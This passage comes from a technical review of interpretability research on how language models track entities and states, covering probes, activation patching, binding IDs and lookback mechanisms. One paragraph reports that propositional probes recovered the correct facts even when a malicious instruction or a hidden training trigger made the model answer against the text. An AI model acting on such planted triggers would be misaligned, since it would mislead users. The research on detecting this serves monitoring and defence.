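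Linear probes recovered both agents' beliefs from the main model with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. This is less impressive than it sounds, since with the agents' roles swapped, probes already reached 0.83 on the untrained network. The edit provides the real test:

1. Describe the model's last-layer vector as a sum of contributions from the two beliefs, $h\approx c+E_1b_1+E_2b_2$, and fit the matrices $E_1$ and $E_2$.
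2. Pick another sequence at random as the donor and calculate the ideal belief about the first agent in it, $b_1'$.
3. Add $E_1(b_1'-b_1)$ to the recipient's vector at the last position.
4. Compare the model's next-token probabilities with the Bayes prediction for the mixed pair of beliefs, $b_1'$ and $b_2$.

An edit that also disturbed the belief about the second agent would miss this target. The score is

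$$1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{edited}\,\|\,\text{target})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{unedited}\,\|\,\text{target})},$$

so an edit that reduces the divergence from 0.5 to 0.01 scores 98%. The edits in the main experiment scored about 98%, whichever agent they concerned.

Usually no text could produce the mixed pair, so memorisation cannot explain the result, as with the impossible Othello boards. Ehrlich and colleagues also tried moving the belief only halfway to the donor's. The output was then 16 to 56 times closer to the Bayes prediction for the halfway belief than to the prediction for the original or donor belief, whichever was nearer. They report that fitting the matrices $E_1$ and $E_2$ was crucial, because edits derived from probes sometimes used low-variance directions with little causal effect, the same failure that Emneby and colleagues describe.

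The method did not work for every pair of agents. The scores fell to 74% and 90% when a different two-state agent replaced the original one, and to 69% and −41% when the roles were swapped. A negative score means the edit left the prediction further from the target than no edit would have. Removing the part of the edit that overlapped with the other agent's contribution raised the −41% only to 14%. The overlap was no larger for these pairs than for those where the edits worked, and Ehrlich and colleagues do not explain the failure.

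Even the successful edits test only the end of the computation, because they are made after the last layer, when only a normalization and the output weights remain. They show that the output depends on the two beliefs in the way Bayes' rule requires, but not that the model would update an edited belief correctly as more tokens arrived. To test that, an experimenter would have to edit an earlier layer and score predictions several tokens later.

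### One edit, two predictions

An edit may produce the right prediction by making some words more likely, without changing the model's estimate of their cause. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, tested for this by checking whether two predictions that should change together did so.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 models, each with 4,051 parameters, on text made of groups of three symbols. One symbol in each group gives a cause, which is plus or minus with equal probability. The other two give its effects, each of which matches the cause with probability $p$. The symbols appear in random order, so the cause often stays hidden until one or both effects have appeared. The cause cannot change within a group, so evidence about it accumulates as it does for a document-type latent. One effect gives log-odds of $\lambda=\ln(p/(1-p))$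 that the cause has the same sign, two effects that agree give $2\lambda$, and two that conflict cancel out. The text uses three contexts, each with its own symbols and a $p$ of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

After one effect, the belief about the cause should determine the predictions for both remaining symbols. If $q$ is the probability that the cause is plus, the probability that the other effect is plus is

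$$pq+(1-p)(1-q).$$

With $p=0.9$, seeing one plus effect makes the probability of a plus cause $q=0.9$, so the other effect should be plus with probability 0.82. An edit that lowers $q$ to 0.1 should lower the probability of a second plus effect to 0.18, while an edit that raises $q$ to nearly 1 should raise it only to about 0.9. An edit that only made plus symbols more likely need not produce these probabilities.

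Mohammadpour and Franke added different multiples of a belief direction to the residual stream, just after the one useful attention layer in these models. One unit of the edit shifted the log-odds of the cause by slightly less than $\lambda$. Across the range they tested, the prediction for the other effect changed by about the amount that Bayes' rule requires, and the match was closest when $p$ was 0.9. The match probably fails for large enough edits, because in their simplified account of the models the log-odds of the cause and of the other effect both grow in proportion to the edit, while under Bayes' rule the log-odds of the other effect can never exceed $\lambda$.

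The edits also showed that the belief direction carries only part of the model's belief. The vector's position along it represents which cause the evidence supports, but two matching effects move the vector no further along it than one does. Most of the added strength of belief comes from the final normalization, which divides the vector by a measure of its size. The vector is smaller after two effects than after one, so the same position along the belief direction has more influence on the output. An edit of a given size therefore changed the model's prediction of the cause more after two effects, by about the factor expected from the normalization.

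Each model had one context in which it was never trained to predict the cause from both effects. In that context, its predictions still favored the correct answer, but the log-odds after two matching effects fell short of $2\lambda$ because the vector shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts. The edits had a correspondingly smaller effect. The models had therefore applied the same mechanism, including its dependence on normalization, to a case absent from their training.

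## Moving an entity's attributes between texts: beakers and cups

An experimenter who edits a model pretrained on ordinary text cannot calculate what every later prediction should be, because no one knows the exact process that generates such text. The experimenter can still use activation patching on two short texts that differ in one fact. Li, Nye and Andreas did this with the beakers of coloured liquid that they also used for their probes.

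Li and colleagues used two transformer models, BART and T5. In each, an encoder turns the whole input into vectors, and a decoder uses these vectors to write a continuation. Each input lists what every beaker contains at the start and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix the contents. The researchers trained both models further to write the next instruction, without showing them what the beakers contained after any instruction.

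The probes were right for 75.0% of beakers with BART and 75.5% with T5. They read the vectors at the words that state a beaker's initial contents, so a fair baseline is to always answer with those contents. This "no change" baseline was right for 62.7% of beakers, and a probe that only recognised the words "2 green" in the vectors would match it. A probe on an untrained network was right for 64.9%. This leaves a gain of 10 to 13 percentage points that could be due to tracking, and Kim and Schuster's analysis implies that nearly all of it comes from emptied beakers.

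### Combining two empty beakers

Li and colleagues also trained probes on single words. The probes predicted a beaker's final contents best from the colour word in its own description. With words about other beakers, they did hardly better than guessing the most common outcome. An experimenter might therefore be able to move one beaker's contents by moving a few vectors. This would have been riskier in TextWorld, where probes lost only 1 to 3 percentage points when they read an object's state from the words for a different object.

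For the transplant, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of texts with the same initial contents. One text ends by emptying beaker A and the other by emptying beaker B. They ran the encoder on both texts and replaced the vectors for B's description in the first run with those from the second. No real text produces the resulting set of vectors. If these vectors represent a situation, both beakers are empty in it, so the decoder should not write an instruction to drain, pour or mix either one. The table gives the share of the decoder's instructions that were consistent with each beaker being empty.

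| Model and vectors | A empty | B empty | Both empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, text that drains A | 96.2% | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| BART, text that drains B | 24.1% | 87.7% | 16.1% |
| BART, transplant | 86.7% | 64.8% | 57.7% |
| T5, text that drains A | 93.0% | 40.8% | 37.9% |
| T5, text that drains B | 37.9% | 87.2% | 29.1% |
| T5, transplant | 86.8% | 84.5% | 75.4% |

Even without an edit, the models sometimes used a beaker just after the text said it had been drained. So if mistakes about A and B were independent, a perfect transplant would score about 84% for BART (0.962 × 0.877) and 81% for T5. T5 came close to its figure, but BART fell well short, mainly because it often still treated B as full.

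Neither document type nor last mention can explain the change. Both texts have the same format and initial contents. The recipient's only instruction is about A, so a decoder that simply avoided the last-mentioned beaker would have kept using B, as the unedited models usually did.

It is less clear what the moved vectors carried. Every donor text emptied B completely, so a mark that B had been drained would have the same effect as a record of how much it held. A donor text that drained only half of B, or refilled it afterwards, would distinguish the two. The transplant also used only computer-generated instructions, which Li and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on.

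The experiment depends on the bidirectional attention in the encoders of BART and T5, which lets the vector for "green" in the opening list include information from an instruction several sentences later. Most current language models work left to right, so they compute that vector only from "green" and the words before it. In such a model, the vectors for B's description would be identical in the two texts, and transplanting them would change nothing. The model has to store the effect of the draining at a later position or work it out when it needs to predict something about B, and in either case it has to link the right beaker with the right contents.

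### Matching tags for names and attributes

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this kind of link in left-to-right models from the Pythia and LLaMA families. In their main task, one sentence says that Alice lives in the capital of France and the next that Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model then has to name the city where one of them lives, which requires keeping track of which person goes with which country.

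Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives both members of a pair a matching tag, which they call a binding ID. For pair number $k$, the vectors at the name $e$ and the country $a$ are

$$Z_E=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad Z_A=f_A(a)+b_A(k),$$

where $f$ represents the word and $b$ the tag. Asked about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

They tested this by exchanging the tags while leaving the words alone. They estimated the difference between the second and first tags, $\Delta=b_A(2)-b_A(1)$, by averaging over 500 samples, so that the differences between particular countries would cancel out. Adding $\Delta$ to the vector for France and subtracting it from the vector for Thailand gives

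$$f_A(\text{France})+b_A(2),\qquad f_A(\text{Thailand})+b_A(1).$$

The model should now answer that Bob lives in Paris. Making the same edit to the names should have the same effect, and the two edits together should cancel each other out. The table shows accuracy, scored against the original text, for a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters.

| Edit | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
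|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

In the last row, the second edit restored the answers that the first had reversed. This is especially good evidence that the edits don't work by damaging the model's vectors, because two damaging edits should do at least as much damage as one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

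The tags do not seem to depend much on the type of text. Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags from texts about three people and three countries, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added tags taken from the same task or from others. Accuracy rose to 88% with tags from the same task, 80% with tags from texts about fruits, 71% with tags from texts about coloured shapes, and 47% with tags from short biographies, compared with 31% with random vectors. The model can therefore reuse much of its tagging system when the subject and wording change, which it could not do with a document-type cue. However, Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task for which the model uses a different method.

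If tags show which words belong together, an experimenter should be able to use them to read whole facts from a model's vectors. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) developed this idea in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Their probes first identify the names and attributes in a text from the vectors at individual words. They then compare these vectors within a "binding subspace", where the vectors for a name and its attribute are similar, and output facts such as "Greg works as a nurse". The researchers developed the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

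In some tests, a malicious instruction, a hidden trigger from training or a gender stereotype led the model to give an answer that contradicted the text, but the probes still recovered the facts as the text stated them. A wrong answer therefore does not prove that the model failed to represent the facts. The model may represent a nurse's name correctly and still choose a name that fits the stereotype. However, the finding shows only that the facts could be decoded, not that the model would have used them without the interference.

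### Three ways to find the right item

The simplest possible basis for a tag is order. The model would record that Bob is the second person in the text and then retrieve the second country. In another experiment, Feng and Steinhardt changed the model's position signals so that the names, or the countries, appeared to trade places, and the answers hardly changed. Even so, the tags could be based on order if the model records the order of the pairs when it first reads them and stores it in the vectors, where a later change to the position signals does not affect it.

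Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that using order alone to locate an item works well only for short lists. Their patching experiment covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and used pairs of texts in which different ways of locating an item lead to different answers.

| Place in the list | Recipient | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
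| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They took the donor's vector at the last token, just before the model retrieves its answer, and put it in the same position in the recipient. If the vector means "look in the second place" (the positional mechanism), the answer should be "jam". If it means "look for Ann's partner" (the lexical mechanism), the answer should be "ale", since Ann loves ale in the recipient. If it points directly to the word "pie" (the reflexive mechanism), the answer should be "pie".

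A model needs the reflexive mechanism for questions whose answer is the first member of a pair, such as "Who loves pie?" A left-to-right model computes the vector for "Ann" before it reads "pie", so that vector cannot contain the information that Ann loves pie. But the vector for "pie" can contain a pointer back to Ann, which the model can follow.

All three mechanisms affected the answers. When the text contained 20 groups of words, position was decisive near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the indicated place, as if the model had only approximate information about position. In these cases, the lexical mechanism helped most when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism helped most when it was the first.

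Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of group $i$:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\!\left(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\right)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb 1[i=i_L]+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb 1[i=i_R].$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms indicate, and the $w$ terms are weights fitted to the model's behaviour. The positional term is a bell curve, widest for places in the middle of the list, while the other two terms each favour a single group. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions scored an average of 0.95 against those of a 2-billion-parameter model. Using exact position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability, because it often gives high probability to the wrong group.

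Replacing the bell curve with an exact position reduced the full formula's score to about 0.85. Testing only two or three pairs would not reveal this, because nearly every pair in such a short list is first or last.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also lengthened the text by putting irrelevant sentences between the groups. This weakened the lexical mechanism, and the model relied somewhat more on position, although the positional signal became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, that signal almost disappeared for the first half of the groups, except for the very first group. They suggest this might explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

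### Beer or tea

The positional and lexical answers, "jam" and "ale", show that a patch can change an answer without carrying over any fact from the donor text. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this process through the layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink.

In the recipient story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes is in the cup, the model answers "coffee". In the donor story, Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". Prakash and colleagues replaced the recipient's vector at the last token before the answer with the donor's, one layer at a time.

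- When they patched any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer".
- When they patched a layer after 56, it answered "tea".

"Beer" is wrong in the recipient and is not the donor's answer, but it is the first drink in the recipient, as tea is in the donor. So at layers 34 to 52, the vector carries a pointer, roughly "the first drink". Between layers 52 and 56, the model follows the pointer to a matching address at the word for the drink and copies the payload, the drink's name, to the last token. Patches at later layers transfer the name itself. The payload patch produced the donor's answer in all 80 story pairs, and the pointer patch consistently had its predicted effect at layers 34 to 52.

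Prakash and colleagues call this kind of retrieval a lookback. An earlier lookback finds which drink belongs to the person and container in the question. The model marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At layers 33 to 38, the vector for each drink contains the marks of its person and container, which together serve as an address. The model matches this address to the marks of the person and container in the question to find the drink's own mark, which becomes the pointer in the next lookback.

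To test this account, they made a donor by swapping the order of the story's two sentences while keeping every person, container and drink the same. They then replaced the vectors for "beer" and "coffee" with the donor's vectors for the same words. The answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably at layers 33 to 38, even though neither drink had been exchanged for the other. Beer came second in the donor, so its vector carried the marks for the second person and second container, which in the recipient are Carla and the cup. The edit changed only the position from which the model retrieved its answer.

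The results were similar when Prakash and colleagues replaced only part of each vector. If $W$ is a projection onto a chosen set of directions, the new vector is

$$h_{\text{new}}=W h_{\text{donor}}+(I-W)h_{\text{recipient}}.$$

This evidence is weaker because the directions were chosen by training a mask to produce the answer that the paper's theory predicted. The full-vector patches do not have this problem.

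Gur-Arieh and colleagues found position to be most reliable for the first and last items, and in a story with only two drinks, each drink is one or the other. In a story with 20 drinks, the same patch would probably be less precise, often selecting a drink near the indicated position or one connected with the donor's question in another way.

### When a character did not see the change

The prompt in these experiments states that characters know only what they do or observe, and that the model should answer "unknown" otherwise. For example, if Carla did not see Bob fill the bottle, she does not know that it contains beer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95.2% of questions correctly when the story did not state who could see whom, and 92.3% when it did. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, answered only 34.9% and 8.5% correctly, so these findings may not apply to models that do poorly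 on the task.

Prakash and colleagues then looked for where the model represents whether one person saw the other. The person in the question could see the other's actions in the donor but not in the recipient, so the right answer for the recipient was "unknown". Patching the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer to the name of a drink, but only at layers 10 to 23. After layer 31, patching the question and answer tokens had the same effect. At layers 24 to 31, neither patch worked alone, but the two together did.

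This gap is consistent with another lookback. According to Prakash and colleagues, by this stage the model has put an address at the sentence about visibility and a matching pointer in the question. Patching one without the other leaves a mismatch, so the model cannot retrieve the information it needs. But we would expect the same gap from any other computation that combines information from both places, so it does not prove that there is a pointer. Blocking attention to earlier sentences gave some evidence that the model retrieves the mark of the person being observed, but Prakash and colleagues present this as speculation.

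If this account is right, the model would store the drink in one place and the information about who saw what in another, and combine them after reading the question. It may therefore have no ready-made record that "Carla believes the bottle contains beer". An experimenter looking for a single vector that represents Carla's belief could fail to find one even though the model answers correctly.

These stories test ignorance more than false belief, because no one refills a container while its owner isn't looking. BigToM, an existing dataset, includes stories with false beliefs. In one of them, a pointer patch at layers 33 to 51 changed the answer from almond milk to oat milk, as the same account predicts. Prakash and colleagues call their BigToM evidence preliminary because the stories don't allow most of the controlled changes that their other experiments needed.

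### Moving an address or moving a fact

The patching example with the chest has the same ambiguity. There, the spoon remains in the donor text and the apple remains in the recipient. If a patch at the last token changes the recipient's answer to "spoon", it could have moved the word "spoon" or only a pointer to the first object in the list. Using a donor text with different objects distinguishes the two.

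| Donor text | Answer if the patch moves a pointer to the first object | Answer if the patch moves the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The chest holds a spoon and an apple. You take the apple. | spoon | spoon |
| The chest holds a coin and a plum. You take the plum. | spoon | coin |

The coin also helps rule out a direct pointer to a word, because the recipient doesn't mention a coin for it to point to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used this method to check that their reflexive mechanism was not just the finished answer. When the donor's answer was "cod" and the recipient had no cod in it, a patch just before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but a patch one layer later did. The later patch shows that the model can output a word that is absent from the text, so a general block on such words did not cause the first failure.

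Moving an address can still be informative. In the chest example, the model has to use the sentence about taking the apple to select the spoon instead of the apple. A pointer to the first object therefore depends on the current state, although it does not describe the chest's contents. If the experimenter used this pointer to edit a text that lists the objects in a different order, the model would select the wrong object. The state edit would appear to have failed even if the pointer had moved perfectly.

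Moving a payload at the last token is not clearly better evidence of a tracked fact, because by then it may be only the word the model is about to output. A stronger test would move the attribute where the text introduces it and then ask several questions. Feng and Steinhardt did this by replacing the vectors for one country with those for a country from another text. If Italy replaced France, for instance, the model would put Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. The new country changed only the answers about the person linked to it, and the model could use it to infer an answer the text never stated.

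But this edit is close to replacing the word "France" with "Italy" in the text, because the vector at a word contains much information about that word. The edit shows that the model can use a stated fact that has been moved, which is different from a state the model has to infer from events. Li and colleagues' transplant is closer to the second case, because the description of beaker B does not mention that it is empty.

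Even there, the transplanted vectors might contain a pointer meaning "the last instruction applies to this beaker". The decoder would follow it to the recipient text's own last instruction, which is to drain A. Both beakers would then seem empty, although no record of an empty beaker had moved between the texts. This is speculative, but easy to test with a recipient text whose last instruction is to pour something into A. If the vectors carry a pointer, B should no longer seem empty.

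### Answers from prior knowledge

An edit can also change an answer by changing how much the model relies on the text. For the chest that holds a spoon, a model might give similar probabilities to "spoon" and to "key", the usual answer in that genre. If an edit makes it answer "spoon", the edit may have supplied the information that the chest holds a spoon, or it may only have made the model rely less on what chests usually contain.

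Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found a direction that could help to separate these explanations. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, they gave models a false statement, such as that Paris is in England, asked where Paris is, and instructed them to answer either from the text or from prior knowledge. After further training on this task, versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 answered with 85 to 95% accuracy. In each model, a single direction at one layer determines which source the model uses. Moving the vector at that layer along this direction switched the answer between "England" and "France", and the same direction worked in related models without the extra training.

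An experimenter could use this direction as a control by keeping the vector's position along it fixed during another edit. If $u$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, $h$ is the original vector and $h'$ is the edited one, the correction is

$$h'\leftarrow h'+\left(u\cdot h-u\cdot h'\right)u.$$

If the edit still changes the answer from "key" to "spoon", the cause can't be a shift along this direction towards the text. The experiments with countries and drinks need this control less, because they pair people with attributes more or less arbitrarily, so the model has no usual answer to fall back on. The control would be more useful for stories in which the stated fact conflicts with a stereotype or a genre convention. However, a direction found with questions such as where Paris is may not also control how much a model relies on genre.

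The control also cannot separate tracking from the recency shortcut, because both use the text.

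## Objects in boxes: what the model does when the state changes

In most of the patching experiments on countries and drinks, the text states a fact once and no later event changes it. Kim and Schuster built their boxes task around such changes. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes and then reports up to 12 operations, which put objects into a box, remove them or move them from one box to another. The text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 2 contains", and the model has to name every object in that box and no others. A shorter text of this kind might read:

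*Box 1 contains the lamp. Box 2 contains the plum. Box 3 contains the rope. Move the lamp from Box 1 to Box 2. Put the coin into Box 3. Move the coin and the rope from Box 3 to Box 1. Box 2 contains ...*

The right answer is "the plum and the lamp". A model that repeated the opening description would answer "the plum", and one that repeated the last-named objects would answer "the coin and the rope". A model that repeated the last object named together with Box 2 would answer only "the lamp".

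The type of text doesn't help the model either, because the objects are random picks from 100 nouns for things that would fit in a box. None of the operations empties a box outright, so no single phrase reveals the answer as "drain" did for the beakers.

Copying from the opening description is the hardest shortcut to block. An operation changes at most two of the seven boxes, so after a few operations most boxes still hold what they held at the start. Kim and Schuster therefore report accuracy separately for each number of operations that affected the box. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) reports that a Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored 28.7% overall on the task, but was right for 97.9% of the boxes that no operation had affected and only 4.3% of the others.

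*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar precaution in another task by asking about entities' relative positions only where they differ from the starting positions. The gap in difficulty between these questions and randomly chosen ones was largest for models that did well after few changes and badly after many, which suggests that such models fall back on the starting positions.

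Kim and Schuster also compare each model with a strong baseline that randomly picks up to three of the objects named in the same clause as the box. To beat it, a model must do more than recognise which objects the text connects with the box.

### GPT-3.5 and training on code

In 2023, GPT-3 and two Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the opening description of the boxes. Of the models in the main comparison, only a version of GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline. It got over a quarter of boxes entirely right even after seven operations had affected them. Its accuracy fell only slightly when the two worked examples in the prompt used different objects and phrasing from the test, so it was not just filling in a pattern from those examples.

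Two variants of the task make the operations depend more on what came before. One includes instructions to move the contents of a box without naming them. The other includes objects such as a big brain and a small brain, and uses only "the brain" when the box holds just one of them. GPT-3.5 started above the baseline on both but fell quickly towards it as the operations accumulated.

All the GPT-3.5 models that Kim and Schuster tested, including one that wasn't trained on human feedback, did better than the GPT-3 models. They proposed that the cause was the code in the GPT-3.5 models' training data. Learning to predict code may require a model to track the current value of each variable, as a programmer must.

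Kim and colleagues compared open models with versions that had received further training on code. Code training consistently improved the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Smaller Llama 2 and Gemma models gained little and often did no better than the baseline. A 70-billion-parameter Code Llama with additional training to follow instructions had the best score on boxes that had changed, 64.9%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code, because the code versions also trained on more data, an extra 500 billion tokens for Code Llama and 2 trillion for DeepSeek-Coder. Further training on mathematics made little difference, but it involved far less data.

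Drożdż and Heilbron suspect that code mainly helps models handle the program-like format of the boxes task. On their stories about tidying a room, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters already matched human readers after training on 300 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text. Pythia's training data also contains some code, so this result does not establish whether they are right.

The two tasks also require different amounts of information. A single sentence can be enough to locate one object, but to say what a box contains, the model has to find all the objects that were put in and leave out those that were removed.

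### Before or after the question

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues examined how CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B and a small Gemma model do this. They reworded the descriptions to put the object before the box number, as in "The peach is in Box 1", so that a model could not find the answer by copying whatever came after "Box 1 contains" earlier in the text. They then used linear probes to test two pairs of hypotheses.

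| Hypothesis | What the probes should find at the last word |
|---|---|
| The model updates a record of every box as it reads | The location of every object |
| The model gathers the contents of one box when the question names it | The contents of that box only |
| The model then applies the changes to that box in order, layer by layer | Earlier contents of the box in earlier layers |
| The model then combines all the changes at once | No such order |

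The last word is "the", as in "Box 1 contains the". To test the first hypothesis, Tang and colleagues trained 100 probes, one per object, to predict which of the seven boxes held the object, or that none did. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time at every layer of CodeLlama-13B, compared with about 12% for guessing. Another 100 probes, which predicted only whether the object was in the queried box, were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The results for Llama-3.1-70B followed the same pattern.

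Most of the objects in a text are not in the queried box, so a probe that always answered "not there" would probably score about 85%, which makes the 90% less impressive. Recall and precision are more informative. At the last word, the probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box (recall), and 57% of the objects they reported were really there (precision). The probes can therefore decode the box's contents, but far from perfectly.

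The model might instead keep its record in several places, for instance by storing each box's contents at the latest sentence about that box. Tang and colleagues looked for this by training probes on the vectors at the box numbers in the operation sentences. For CodeLlama-13B, the probes' accuracy was 88%, but recall was only 29% and precision 13%. For Llama-3.1-70B, recall was 51% and precision 15%. These probes read only the last layer, where a vector mainly serves to predict the next word, so they could have missed a record in the middle layers, where the Othello models' boards often had the most effect. However, a different set of probes, which had to predict every object's status up to that point in the text, also did little better than guessing.

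The second pair of hypotheses concerns what the model does after the question appears. Suppose Box 1 starts with a peach, then someone puts in a watch and later moves in an apple. A model that applied the changes in order should represent the peach alone in an early layer, the peach and the watch in a later one, and all three after that. Tang and colleagues trained separate probes for each of these states and found no such order in either model. The probes for the earlier contents worked best in about the same layers as the probe for the final contents but were less accurate, as expected if they were detecting the objects that the two states share.

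Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant information in parallel at the last word rather than keeping a running state. They contrast this with the layer-by-layer computation that other researchers found in models trained on permutations, and suspect that models don't need to work step by step when every operation names its object.

The evidence for this conclusion is fairly good, but it comes from conditions in which the models did badly. Tang and colleagues probed the models without worked examples in the prompt. In that setting, CodeLlama-13B named the exact contents of a non-empty box only 12.6% of the time after one operation on it. Llama-3.1-70B was right 28.8% of the time, including empty boxes, compared with 91.3% when the prompt contained two examples. For the second pair of hypotheses, Tang and colleagues used only texts that the model had answered correctly,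 which removes most of this worry. The evidence against a running record would be stronger if they had also probed Llama-3.1-70B with the two examples in its prompt.

### The tag on a removed object

The model handles an object added to a box much as it handles one from the opening description. Tang and colleagues traced which attention heads contribute to naming an object that an operation put into the box, and compared them with the heads that retrieve an object from the description. The early heads, which link the object to its box, were mostly different but did much the same job. Later on, the model used the same directions in the residual stream to pass along the object's position in the text, much like the pointers in the stories about drinks. The model still had trouble combining the two sources, and CodeLlama-13B usually listed either the objects from the description or those added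 later, rarely both.

Removal is harder to study because success means a word does not appear. Tang and colleagues compared texts with and without a removal sentence and measured how each object's logit (the score the model turns into a probability) changed at the last word. Adding "Remove the apple from Box 0" raised the logits of most objects in the text. The apple's logit rose the least, so the apple fell in the ranking of likely next words.

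The model's score for "apple" also fell when the apple was in Box 1, the sentence removed it from Box 1, and the question was about Box 0. The removal should have made no difference, because the apple was never in Box 0. The score fell less than it did when the apple was removed from the box in the question, which suggests that the model has some record of which box the removal concerned. Most of the other models tested showed the same pattern, including two that Tang and colleagues list as having no code in their training data, so code training is probably not responsible.

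Tang and colleagues proposed that the model tags the object as removed and that the tag suppresses the object's word whichever box the question is about. To find the tag, they trained probes to classify each object-box pair as "does not exist", "exists" or "removed". For the object and box named in a sentence, the probes were highly accurate at both the object's word and the box number. As the text got longer, their accuracy declined at the box number but stayed steady at the object's word.

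The researchers then erased the information at one of the two places. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions that the probe uses, the edited vector is

$$h'=(I-P)\,h,$$

from which the probe can no longer tell the three classes apart. They applied this to 100 texts with a single removal, all of which the model had answered correctly, and counted an edit as a success if the model now named the removed object and still named the others in the box.

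The edit often succeeded in the early layers when made at the object's word, but failed at every layer when made at the box number. It also failed there when Tang and colleagues edited many layers together, reversed the removal signal or strengthened the "exists" signal. Erasing at the box number did work for objects that an operation had put into a box, so the method can affect what a model uses there. The results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar. Both models therefore carry decodable information at the box number about what was removed from where, but do not seem to use it.

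Word order may explain why the suppression isn't specific to the box. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", a left-to-right model computes the vector for "jar" after it has read "Remove" but before it has read "Box 2". It can mark the jar as removed at that word, but the mark can't depend on which box the sentence names. An experiment could test this by using "From Box 2, remove the jar" instead and checking whether the suppression becomes specific to the box.

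Tang and colleagues could not trace how the tag affects the answer. To test whether the model passes on the removed object's position, as it does for added objects, they patched the whole removal sentence from another text. The predicted answer appeared only about 15% of the time.

According to Tang and colleagues, when an object moves, the model tags it as removed and also marks it as present in its new box. If the tag completely suppressed the object's name, the model could never name an object that had moved. The new mark must often outweigh the tag, so the tag is better described as making the name less likely everywhere than as deleting the object.

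### Three tests that follow from the tag

The standard boxes dataset could not reveal the tag because using it never leads a model to a wrong answer. Each object appears only once among the boxes, objects are removed only from boxes that hold them, and no removed object returns. Removing the jar from Box 2 therefore changes the correct answers exactly as removing all jars from the world would. Kim and Schuster's variant with a big and a small brain might have exposed the difference, since a tag on "brain" could suppress both, but they did not test for this.

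Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which a global removal gives the wrong answer. The examples below leave out the other boxes.

- **Removing an object from a box it was never in.** The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- **The same kind of object in two boxes.** There is a pill in Box 0, and a jar and a pill in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain both the jar and the pill.
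- **Removing an object and returning it.** The cup is in Box 0 and the plum is in Box 1. Remove the plum from Box 1, then put it into Box 0. Box 0 should contain both the cup and the plum.

The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object. It also shows how many of these failures Tang and colleagues repaired by erasing the tag at the object's word in the removal sentence, at whichever single layer worked best.

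| Situation | CodeLlama-13B failures | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B failures | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object was never in that box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Object removed, then returned | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

These tests are valuable because the researchers predicted the failures from the model's internal computation, and the repairs link most of the failures in the first two rows to the tag. After the repair, CodeLlama-13B would still fail on about 29% of texts in the first row and 15% in the second.

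The test with the same object in two boxes is the easiest to interpret. In the first test, a person told to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it might conclude that the writer meant the box that does. Tang and colleagues didn't give the texts to human readers, so it is unclear how many people would also say that the hat was gone.

The third test's result for CodeLlama-13B is hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues suggest that the repair worked less often because the model must also order the removal and the return correctly. But this model often omits an object that an operation put into a box, even when the object was never removed, because it tends to list either the old contents or the new. Some of the 62% may therefore have nothing to do with removal. Repeating the test with a plum that the text hasn't mentioned before would show how much. For Llama-3.1-70B, a failure rate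 of 1% means two to four texts out of 300, which is too few to learn much from the 50% repair rate.

### Small changes to a conversation

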